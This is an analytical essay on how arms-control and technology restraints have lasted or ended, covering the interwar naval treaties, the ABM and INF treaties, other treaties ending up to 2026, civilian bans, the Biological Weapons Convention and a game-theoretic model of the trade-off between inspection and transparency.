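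No delegation changed its position at the London conference of December 1935. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal fleets would not provide equal security, because a country's defence also depended on its geography, including its distance from other powers and how many outlying possessions it had to protect. A Japanese fleet as large as the American one would be far larger than Japan needed to defend its own waters. The Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January 1936, after the other delegations had again rejected the common limit. The Washington treaty and most of the 1930 treaty expired on 31 December.

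The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, does not limit the total size of a fleet. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for a battleship and lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, but the 16-inch limit would return if Japan or Italy did not agree to the change by April 1937. Governments had to share their annual building plans and give four months' notice before starting a ship. They could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did, and could suspend the treaty in wartime.

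Davis told the Senate that the Washington treaty had ended because of its rigidity and that the more flexible 1936 treaty "may be more enduring" (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936)). It lasted less than three years. Japan stayed out and built the largest battleships in the world, and Britain denounced the naval treaties in September 1939, when war began. The 1936 treaty began under much worse conditions than the one it replaced, so its short life doesn't show that flexibility makes agreements end sooner.

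### Why did Japan give notice?

Japan said it ended the treaty because the ratios were unequal, and there is no reason to think it was insincere. When Japan accepted 60% at Washington, Katō Kanji reportedly wept and declared that war with America had begun. But the ratio had not changed between 1922, when Japan accepted it, and 1934, when it gave notice. Japan's position in smaller ships had even improved, and after the navy got 70% overall, it asked for parity. France and Italy had much lower allowances and did not end the treaty, although they refused to join the most important new limits in 1930.

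The ratio may have become harder for Japan to accept as the United States began to use its full allowance. Congress had been slow to pay for new ships in the 1920s, so Japan's fleet was stronger relative to America's than the treaty figures suggested. President Roosevelt began expanding the American fleet soon after taking office in 1933, and the next year he persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years. Japan's leaders may have begun to expect their fleet to fall behind under a limit that had previously restrained the United States. This would help explain why Japan objected more strongly in 1934, but its admirals would have wanted a larger share even without the American expansion.

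In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (2017), the political scientist Lionel Fatton looks instead at the relationship between Japan's navy and its government. He argues that it was reasonable for the navy to oppose arms control that it thought endangered the country, since that was its job, but that the government should have weighed this advice against diplomacy. In his view, it failed to do so because of faults in civil–military relations dating from the early Meiji era, in the late nineteenth century. In a later book, Fatton adds that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

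There is good evidence that Japan's navy drove the decision to end the treaty. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's long public relations campaign, describes how the navy entered the debate more directly from mid-1933. When news of the decision came in December 1934, naval authorities joyfully relayed it by wireless to squadrons and bases, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

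Fatton's explanation doesn't by itself account for the timing, because the constitutional arrangements were just as faulty in 1922 and 1930, when Japan accepted the limits. In 1922 the minister who led the navy supported the treaty, and in 1930 a determined prime minister, Hamaguchi, had the emperor's help. By 1934 the treaty's opponents controlled the navy, and Hamaguchi's fate was a warning to any politician who might resist them. Dingman also mentions a barely averted military coup, but if he means the attempt of February 1936, it came more than a year after Japan gave notice.

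Civilian control might not have saved the treaties by then either. The Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936) relayed a Japanese newspaper's account of a clash just before the walkout between naval spokesmen, who demanded an early break, and the Foreign Office, which wanted to keep negotiating. But the Foreign Office wanted to use the extra time to win support for the common upper limit, which the Americans and British had already rejected, so the two sides in Tokyo were disagreeing about tactics. Civilian control would have made a difference only if the civilians had wanted a different policy, and probably several years earlier.

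Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, offered a third explanation, that the system was vulnerable because it covered neither every region nor every kind of weapon. The cruiser race supports this, since it soured relations and caused the failure at Geneva. Yet the limits survived seven years with the cruiser gap open and only six after the London treaty closed it for the three largest navies. Closing it also provoked the crisis that strengthened the treaties' opponents in Japan. The 1963 test ban allowed underground testing, which suggests that a gap can even help an agreement last by leaving a dissatisfied military an alternative.

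A more damaging gap was political. At Washington, nine countries had also promised by treaty to respect China's territory, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria made that promise look worthless. According to an American telegram of December 1934 in the State Department records, Japan had "a legal right" to end the naval treaty, and its illegal act was to violate the treaty on China. More complete limits on ships would not have settled the dispute over China. By 1936 Davis was citing instability in East Asia, Europe and Africa as a reason not to accept any loss of relative security.

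The Washington treaty's end date is the weakest explanation for why the limits ended in 1936. That was the earliest the treaty could end, and it would have continued if no country had given notice, but Japan chose to do so. If Japan had waited until March 1935, the treaty would have lasted until March 1937.

The London treaty had a fixed end date and required a conference, which forced a divided government in Tokyo to take a position at a bad time. If the limits had continued automatically, the treaty's supporters could have defended them by doing nothing. That might have preserved the limits for another year or two, but probably not much longer, because the Japanese navy was determined to leave, the United States was rebuilding its fleet, and Japan had already walked out of the League of Nations.

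One part of the London treaty had no end date, but that did not ensure that countries obeyed it. It forbade submarines from sinking a merchant ship before getting the crew and passengers to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. American admirals still prepared for unrestricted submarine warfare, and the United States waged it against Japan in World War II.

Economic thinking also changed. Dingman points out that in the 1920s politicians believed that cutting government spending, especially on weapons, would make their countries richer. By the mid-1930s, borrowing money to build warships seemed to revive growth, most quickly in Japan. The Depression first helped the naval limits and then weakened them. But it affected all the parties and only Japan gave notice of withdrawal, so it probably removed a reason to stay but did not itself cause Japan to leave.

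These changes happened within a few years of each other, and a single case isn't enough to separate their effects precisely. But the shift of power within Japan's navy fits the order of events best, and it explains why Japan came to reject unequal limits it had accepted twice.

### What the limits achieved

The treaties constrained the naval powers while they were in force. The powers scrapped ships as the Washington treaty directed, including some still under construction. Apart from finishing the ships the treaty allowed, the United States and Japan could not build battleships for almost fifteen years. Historians generally agree that the system saved money and improved relations for a time, according to Dingman. Hall identifies an unplanned benefit, that Britain gave up its naval supremacy to the United States with little friction. Calling the new arrangement "parity" made this easier to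 accept.

Costlow is more sceptical, and argues that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions governments had already made. Since 1919, Britain had budgeted on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Katō Tomosaburō had concluded that Japan could not complete its programme of eight battleships and eight large cruisers, and he wanted an excuse to drop it. If so, part of the restraint would have happened anyway. But each government would have found it harder to stop while its rivals kept building, and the treaty reassured them that they would all stop together.

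Costlow also blames the treaty for slowing American and British rearmament in the 1930s. This seems to conflict with the claim that the treaty changed little, although an agreement can require little when countries sign it and much more ten years later. For much of the period, the American fleet was below its treaty limits, so those limits did not prevent Congress from paying for more ships. Costlow argues that politicians expected further limits and did not want to pay for ships they might soon have to scrap. That may have caused some of the delay, but isolationism and tight budgets would have caused delay too.

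The military effects were mixed. Japanese officials warned in a September 1941 government paper that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was an argument for attacking soon. Costlow thinks that slow rearmament had given Japan this opportunity. But Dingman credits the limits on money, ships and bases with making American admirals more inventive. They improved their carriers and submarines and worked out how to cross the Pacific without fortified bases on the way.

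### The lessons of 1930, and later ones

A list of successful restraints drawn up at the end of 1930 would probably have put the naval treaties near the top. The Washington limits had been in force for seven years and had survived the failed Geneva conference, and a companion treaty now covered smaller ships. The obvious lessons would have been to base limits on existing strength, even if this made them unequal, to choose weapons that are easy to count, and to hold regular conferences so that the terms could adapt. The treaties still had all of these features when Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty.

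In 1930 the Washington treaty was a censored case, since nobody knew how long it would last. The 25-year rule for durable restraints would have kept it off the list, but a researcher following that rule would also have ignored the most relevant agreement of the time.

The governments that met in London had compared the Washington conference, which produced a treaty, with the Geneva conference, which did not. They concluded that senior civilians should lead the talks and restrain their admirals. The comparison was sensible because it included a failure as well as a success, and it probably helped them reach agreement. But they could learn from it only how to get a treaty signed. In Japan, overruling the naval staff secured the signature but also provoked the reaction that later helped end the limits. The governments could not have learned about this reaction by comparing the two conferences,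 because it had not yet happened.

After 1936 people drew different lessons from the same conference, as the historian Ernest May describes in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). In the 1920s people saw it as an example of how boldness could bring about disarmament, and commentators criticised later negotiators for lacking Hughes's courage. In the 1930s and 1940s, as countries resumed building warships, it became an example of wishful thinking, because people now judged it knowing what had followed.

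Japan left the naval treaty by giving the required notice, and stricter enforcement of the limits would not have removed its right to leave. The naval treaties therefore give little support to the argument, made by sceptics early in the Cold War, that any international control of nuclear weapons would need strict enforcement. Enforcement might have helped if the treaty had also punished lawful withdrawal, but Japan might then have refused to sign.

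In the 1970s and 1980s, when American and Soviet arms talks were running into trouble at home, political scientists cited the conference as a warning against agreements without lasting public support. In 1994, May wondered whether the post-Cold War order could survive a shock like the Depression. The history of this one failed system gives some support to each of these lessons, but people seem to have chosen among them partly according to the problem they were facing.

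The political scientist Hedley Bull drew a lesson that depends less on how the naval limits ended. He warned American and Soviet negotiators that limits on battleships had encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and that limits on long-range nuclear weapons might have a similar effect. A careful observer could have noticed the same kind of shift in the 1920s, when navies were building cruisers up to the new maximum size and the Washington treaty still looked like a success.

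## What ended restraints that had already lasted for decades?

The naval limits never reached 25 years, but restraints that pass that mark can end too, or start to come apart.

| Restraint | Began | Turned 25 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 1997 | Ended in 2002 |
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | 1998 | The president ordered its repeal in 2025 |
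| Denmark's decision to plan without nuclear power | 1985 | 2010 | The government reopened the question in 2025 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | 2013 | Ended in 2019 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1992 | 2017 | Russia left in 2023 |
| Ban on anti-personnel landmines | 1999 | 2024 | Five members left in 2025 and 2026 |

The lessons a researcher drew from long-lasting restraints would have depended on the year of the study. In 2001, the list would have included the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the researcher might have concluded that agreements last when two superpowers can watch each other by satellite. By 2016, that treaty had ended and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had lasted long enough to be listed, which would have suggested a lesson about inspectors. In early 2025, neither treaty would have been on the list, but the landmine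 ban had just lasted long enough to join it, so the researcher might have credited humanitarian campaigners.

Age seems to have done little to protect these restraints. Countries most often left arms treaties because they feared a country that the treaty did not bind, and in the United States, usually only a new president acted on that fear. A violation was central to the end of one treaty but was only part of the cause. New technology mattered most for supersonic flight.

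### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that a country able to block most of a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty had no end date and let each side keep a small defence, at two sites and later at one, with at most 100 interceptors.

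By 2000, the Soviet Union no longer existed, North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and American interceptors had begun to hit their targets in some tests. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national missile defence. Russia refused, and Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, George W. Bush. The Congressional Research Service recounts that Bush and many of his officials questioned how much formal agreements could do for American security, and that he first planned to cut nuclear forces without one.

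The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was easy to leave. Under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, a party had to give six months' notice and state what the events were, but no one else had to agree that they were extraordinary. George W. Bush gave notice to Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces the withdrawal notice. In it, the United States pointed out that its treaty partner, the Soviet Union, had ceased to exist in 1991 and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It argued that other states and non-state groups were acquiring weapons of mass destruction, that several states were developing long-range missiles, and that it had to be able to defend itself. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

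The argument about new missile states was serious, because no agreement between Washington and Moscow could restrain North Korea. Bush's references to the attacks of 11 September were a weaker argument, because the hijackers had used airliners, which a missile defence would not have stopped. The attacks may still have made the decision easier to defend at home.

President Putin responded calmly. In a statement that Lavrov (2001) circulated in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, Putin called the decision mistaken but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. He also disclosed that the United States had repeatedly proposed a joint withdrawal and that Russia had refused. Both presidents were planning deep cuts in their nuclear forces anyway.

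Japan had left the naval treaties as its relations with the other powers got worse. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended partly because relations between the United States and Russia had improved, which made it easy to leave and let Bush argue that the treaty was out of date. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) criticized the treaty's age, calling it an "almost 30-year-old treaty".

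Russia reacted calmly at first to the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but this did not last. The treaty had barred both sides from deploying missile defences abroad, and by 2007 the Bush administration was planning to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Putin threatened to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty so that Russia could aim missiles at the new sites. The end of the first treaty had made the second less secure, so the two endings are not fully independent pieces of evidence.

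### The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The second treaty had the same kind of withdrawal clause, but this time the United States accused Russia of cheating. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) sets out the American case. Russia probably began to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. It tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land to less than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked illegal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of the forbidden range.

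Inspectors played no part in discovering this. The treaty provided for only thirteen years of inspections, enough to confirm that both sides had destroyed their missiles and stopped making them, and these ended in 2001. A study that classes the treaty as strictly inspected is therefore wrong about the eighteen years that followed.

American officials saw suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia did not acknowledge the missile until the United States published its name in late 2017, and then said its range was under 480 kilometres. Russia's own most important complaint was that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve any of them.

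In January 2019 Russia offered to show its 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania were harmless. The United States refused, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it, and demanded that Russia destroy every 9M729.

By then President Trump had announced, in October 2018, that the United States would leave. After Chancellor Merkel and other allies talked to him, he gave Russia 60 days to comply. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) explains the two legal steps the United States took on 2 February 2019. The United States suspended its obligations at once, under the general rule that a serious breach by one party frees the other, and gave six months' notice under the withdrawal clause. Russia also suspended the treaty and blamed the Americans. The treaty ended on 2 August.

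The violation does not explain the timing very well, since the United States had stayed in the treaty for more than four years after making its accusation public. In 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, told senators that the breach would not give Russia a significant military advantage, and that December a senior State Department official was still calling the treaty a pillar of international security. One change came in spring 2018, when John Bolton became national security adviser. In 2014 he had co-written an article called "An Obsolete Treaty Even Before Russia Cheated".

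Bolton's side saw the treaty as obsolete largely because China had never joined. According to the White House (2019), China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned ranges. Russia had made the same complaint in 2007, when its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The two governments then jointly supported opening the treaty to other countries, but none joined, and China still opposed the idea in 2019.

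Both parties therefore had reasons to want these missiles again. Russia secretly built one, and the United States left the treaty. If China had joined, Russia might have cheated anyway, since it also wanted to threaten targets in NATO countries, but the United States would have had a stronger case for staying. Russia's breach also made leaving easier to justify. European allies were reportedly dismayed when Trump first announced his plan, but by February 2019 all of NATO supported it, and it's hard to believe they would have done so if his only argument had been about Asia.

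Russia afterwards promised not to deploy missiles of this range as long as the United States didn't. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia ended this informal moratorium on 4 August 2025, after six years, citing American progress towards deploying such missiles.

### Four more treaties under strain

Four other agreements have ended or lost important members since 2020. Two of them have more than one plausible age, because a party to each stopped carrying it out years before it legally ended.

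| Agreement | In force from | What happened | Age | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1992 | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it | 15 or about 31 | NATO's growth and disputes over Russian troops abroad, then the war in Ukraine |
| Open Skies | 2002 | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | Almost 19 and almost 20 | Alleged Russian violations, then the American exit |
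| New START | 2011 | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026 | 12 or 15 | Its term ran out, and the United States wanted a broader deal |
| Landmine ban | 1999 | Five of Russia's neighbours left between December 2025 and February 2026 | 26 | Fear of Russia, which had never joined |

The conventional forces treaty set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, it helped destroy more than 70,000 pieces of equipment. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved before the treaty took effect, so ceilings for two blocs no longer made sense. In 1999 the treaty's members agreed on a version with national ceilings, which would have fixed this, but NATO countries refused to ratify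 it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia never fully did so, and in 2007 it stopped supplying the required data and accepting inspections.

The treaty then stayed in force for almost sixteen years without its largest military power taking part. Russia formally left in 2023, citing NATO's expansion and the unratified 1999 agreement among its reasons. NATO said it was unsustainable for its members to observe the treaty when Russia did not. The United States suspended its part on the ground that circumstances had fundamentally changed (Sullivan, 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*). Although the treaty formally lasted long enough to count as durable, it failed in practice after fifteen years.

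The Treaty on Open Skies let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It banned no weapon, so it supported technology restraints more than it was one. The Trump administration withdrew the United States after complaining that Russia had restricted access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass data to the Americans. Sixteen European countries rejected the ultimatum and Russia left too, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The other 32 members pledged to continue the treaty.

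As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American exit, but the change of government did not reverse it. Rejoining would normally have required the approval of two thirds of the Senate, even though a president had been able to leave without a vote. Biden's officials also worried that returning would reward Russia while it was still violating the treaty, and in May 2021 they told Russia that the United States would not rejoin.

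The 2020 election helped New START last longer. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and was due to expire in February 2021. The Trump administration had not supported a full five-year extension, but Biden announced his support for one on his first full day in office. The treaty permitted no second extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its main limits for another year, though without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally answered.

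When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear powers were left with no binding limit on their deployed long-range weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports the American reasons: officials wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range and novel weapons, and they wanted to deal with China's growing arsenal. China declined to take part. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. This was the kind of informal pause that failed in 1961 but has held for nuclear tests since the 1990s.

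The landmine ban is still in force for most of its members, which numbered 165 before the departures. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, citing the worsened security situation, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026). The mine-clearance charity MAG noted that Poland was due to leave on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, points out that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. The five had belonged for about 13 to 22 years, going by the dates in *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026).

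All five were responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which Russia has used landmines extensively. They had given up a cheap defensive weapon when a land war with Russia seemed unlikely, and they wanted it back when one seemed possible. Landmines had not improved, and nobody had accused another member of cheating.

The landmine ban treaty's exit rules may have encouraged Poland and the Baltic states to leave sooner. A member must give six months' notice and cannot leave during an armed conflict, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. The drafters wanted to hold states to the ban when they would be most tempted to use mines, but the rule also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before it starts. Ukraine, which was already at war and could not leave, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead.

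### Supersonic flight and nuclear power

Some old civilian restraints have come under pressure too, even without an enemy to provide a reason for abandoning them. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of sonic booms. The government had tested public tolerance in 1964 by producing more than a thousand booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with them.

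The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land cost American industry little at first. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so the only Western aircraft the ban affected was the British and French Concorde. After Concorde retired in 2003, no airline had a supersonic plane. The ban's long life is therefore weak evidence that it could withstand pressure, because it faced hardly any for about twenty years.

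Pressure to repeal the speed limit returned as aircraft improved. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test plane faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The plane flew at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upwards. On 6 June President Trump ordered the aviation agency to repeal the limit within 180 days and replace it with a standard based on noise.

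New technology seems to be the main cause here, helped by a sympathetic government and companies with products to sell. Regulators limited speed in 1973 because every supersonic airliner they could foresee would be loud. If quiet ones become practical, a noise limit would protect people on the ground just as well, so replacing the speed limit would not be a failure. The restraint will have collapsed after 52 years if the new standard allows loud aircraft.

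Restraints on nuclear power came up for review in four European countries in 2025, and their ages differed enormously.

| Country | Restraint | Age in 2025 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Parliament excluded nuclear power from energy planning in 1985 | 40 | The government decided to study small modern reactors |
| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, and the last reactors closed in 1990 | 38 | The government sent parliament a bill to allow it again |
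| Belgium | A 2003 law required reactors to close and banned new ones | 22 | Parliament repealed the phase-out in May |
| Switzerland | A ban on new plants took effect in 2018 | 7 | The government proposed lifting it in August |

The causes were similar in all four cases. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas expensive and unreliable, governments had promised to cut carbon emissions, and small reactors looked more promising, though hardly anyone had built one commercially. New governments helped in Belgium and Italy. But Belgium's previous coalition, which included the Greens, had already agreed to keep two reactors running longer, and the Danish government that reconsidered had been in office since 2022.

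Only Belgium completed a repeal that year. It was also the only one of the four whose reactors had been about to close under its restraint, and because they still worked, a vote could have an immediate effect. Denmark has never had a nuclear power station, and Italy has had none running for decades. If either country changed its law, new plants would still take many years and a great deal of money to build. Old restraints on nuclear power may thus continue to limit it after they are repealed, because the engineers have retired and the sites are gone.

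### Did age protect any of them?

These cases cannot show how often old restraints end, because they were all selected for having ended or come under threat. The 17 agreements that took effect among Scher and colleagues' precedents for an AI treaty are a slightly better sample. In their first 25 years, the agreements spent a combined total of about 350 years in force, and five ended, a rate of 1.4% a year. The other 12 lasted beyond 25 years and had spent a combined total of about 220 more years in force by the end of 2026. Three of them ended in that time, which is also a rate of 1.4% a year.

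In these figures, a restraint's age made no difference to how likely it was to end, but the sample has only eight endings and is far from random. It omits short-lived pauses such as the test moratorium. Adding them would raise the rate at which young restraints ended and make older ones look safer. That result would still be ambiguous, since the rate can fall simply because the fragile restraints have already ended.

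The way the treaties ended gives another reason for doubt. Leaving a thirty-year-old treaty took the same six months' notice as leaving a new one. None of the governments that left seems to have found the treaty's age a serious obstacle, and Bush cited it as a reason to leave. A treaty reflects the rivalries of the time when it was written. If the parties can't update it, as the Europeans failed to do with their conventional forces treaty, it can become less useful to them every year.

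Changes of government mattered a great deal in the United States, where new presidents ended three of these treaties and another extended a fourth. But a change of government was not essential. Putin was president both when Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty and when it left, and most of the countries that left the landmine ban had broad support at home for leaving. New presidents also acted for reasons that predated them. Russia had complained about other countries' missiles more than a decade before Trump did.

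### Treaties that survive while a member breaks them

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, has lasted longer than nearly all the arms treaties described above. It was still in force in 2026, 51 years after it took effect. For much of that time, the Soviet Union, a founding member, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

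The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of three governments that kept its official documents. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The next year the United States said publicly that it suspected a leak from the laboratory, but it could not prove it.

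The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Members later negotiated a verification protocol, but the Bush administration rejected it in 2001.

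This breach did not end the convention, while a single type of missile helped end the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, partly because the missile was easier to detect. American intelligence could follow missile tests and eventually identify the missile, but a fermenter that makes anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. A treaty can stay in force longer when violations are easier to hide, so some restraints may be on the list of survivors because of poor verification.

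Detection can't be the whole explanation, because in 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but stayed in it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 after deciding that they added little to its nuclear forces, so it had almost nothing to gain by leaving. When it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, it did want the missiles the treaty banned, mainly for use against China. A broken treaty can apparently last a long time if the members who still obey it don't want to do what it forbids.

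Whether the convention counts as a survivor depends on how one reads "largely observed". As far as anyone knows, the great majority of its members have never had such weapons, but judged by the amount of weapons work that went on, the ban failed badly for almost two decades. It is probably fairest to keep it on the list but record the breach beside it, so that nobody credits the treaty with having stopped the Soviet programme. Since 2021 the United States has accused Russia of still running an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies. Both remain members.

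## What do restraints that were proposed but never adopted add?

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted partly because most of its members had little interest in the weapons it bans. Governments sort themselves by that interest before a treaty begins, when they decide whether to sign. Comparing restraints that lasted with restraints that collapsed therefore covers only the proposals that enough governments found acceptable.

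This first filter can make a feature seem to help restraints last when it only helped them get adopted. In another invented example, governments consider 100 proposals, 50 easy to monitor and 50 hard. They adopt 20 of the easy ones and two of the hard ones, and half of each kind survive. Ten of the 11 survivors are easy to monitor, but so are ten of the 11 that collapse. Ease of monitoring made a proposal ten times as likely to be adopted but had no effect on how long it lasted. Someone who studied only the 22 adopted restraints could hardly test whether ease of monitoring affected survival, because only two were hard to monitor.

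Rejected proposals, such as those in Kreps's dataset, show what the filter removes.

### A model of why states reject arms control

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse arms control agreements because the inspections that could remove fear of cheating would also reveal too much to the other side. They refuse even though an arms race costs both sides money, and both would do better with an agreement that left them equally strong for less.

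Their model has a state B that might arm and a state A that worries about it. In each round the two divide a disputed benefit worth 1. Each later round counts for less by a factor δ, so all the rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ). A round goes as follows:

1. A offers B a share of the benefit, or else takes a costly action such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game.
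2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns of the new weapon.
4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ<sub>c</sub> when B is closed and a higher probability τ<sub>o</sub> when B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

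Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, because a stronger B can demand a larger share. A either puts up with this or fights. In a deal, A gives B a more generous share for as long as it detects no cheating. Let S be the surplus, meaning the value that the two sides together save by avoiding arms and conflict. A deal in which B stays closed is possible if and only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S\;\ge\;-k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_c^B]$$

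The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the gain from having the weapon, discounted by one round, minus the cost of trying. W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> is what B would get from a conflict once armed, and V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup> is what B gets if the deal breaks down before then. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because A detects it.

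In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so all the rounds together are worth 10. If the two sides fight now, A gets 6.5, B gets 2 and the fighting destroys 1.5. With the new weapon, B would get 7. Trying to get the weapon lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. Cheating therefore gains B 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a deal is possible only if A would detect at least 49% of failed attempts. If A's satellites and spies would detect only 30%, the two sides need inspectors.

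If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection short of perfect would always make a deal possible, however decisive the weapon. But inspectors who visit a base to look for a banned missile also see how many guards it has and what else it contains, which would help A in a conflict. An open deal therefore also requires that what A could get by attacking with this knowledge, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, not exceed the total available.

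In the example, inspections may therefore raise A's payoff from a conflict from 6.5 to about 7.1, but no further. If each extra percentage point of detection shifts 0.01 from B to A in a conflict, a deal is possible with detection anywhere between 53% and 91%. (The minimum is now above 49% because inspections weaken B, which makes a new weapon worth more to it.) If each point shifts 0.05, the transparency–security trade-off rules out a deal at any level of inspection, because B cannot safely allow detection above 42%, which is less than A needs.

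The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, since inspectors then have to visit more places. It is also worse when those places hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans. Inspectors could check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs at a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs.

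### Does the trade-off explain real failures?

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that protected him, which had also hidden the weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

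Their second case is the period between the world wars, when governments agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, but a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept inspectors on its own soil, partly because they would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low. A minister warned in 1933 that an inspection would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

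The naval evidence is more mixed than this suggests. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) lists many violations of the Washington treaty. Two American aircraft carriers displaced closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. The paper also counts the giant battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the limits had expired. It cites research that found the United States had missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could overlook a small excess but argue that such an excess mattered little. Japan's open withdrawal from the treaty supports their argument.

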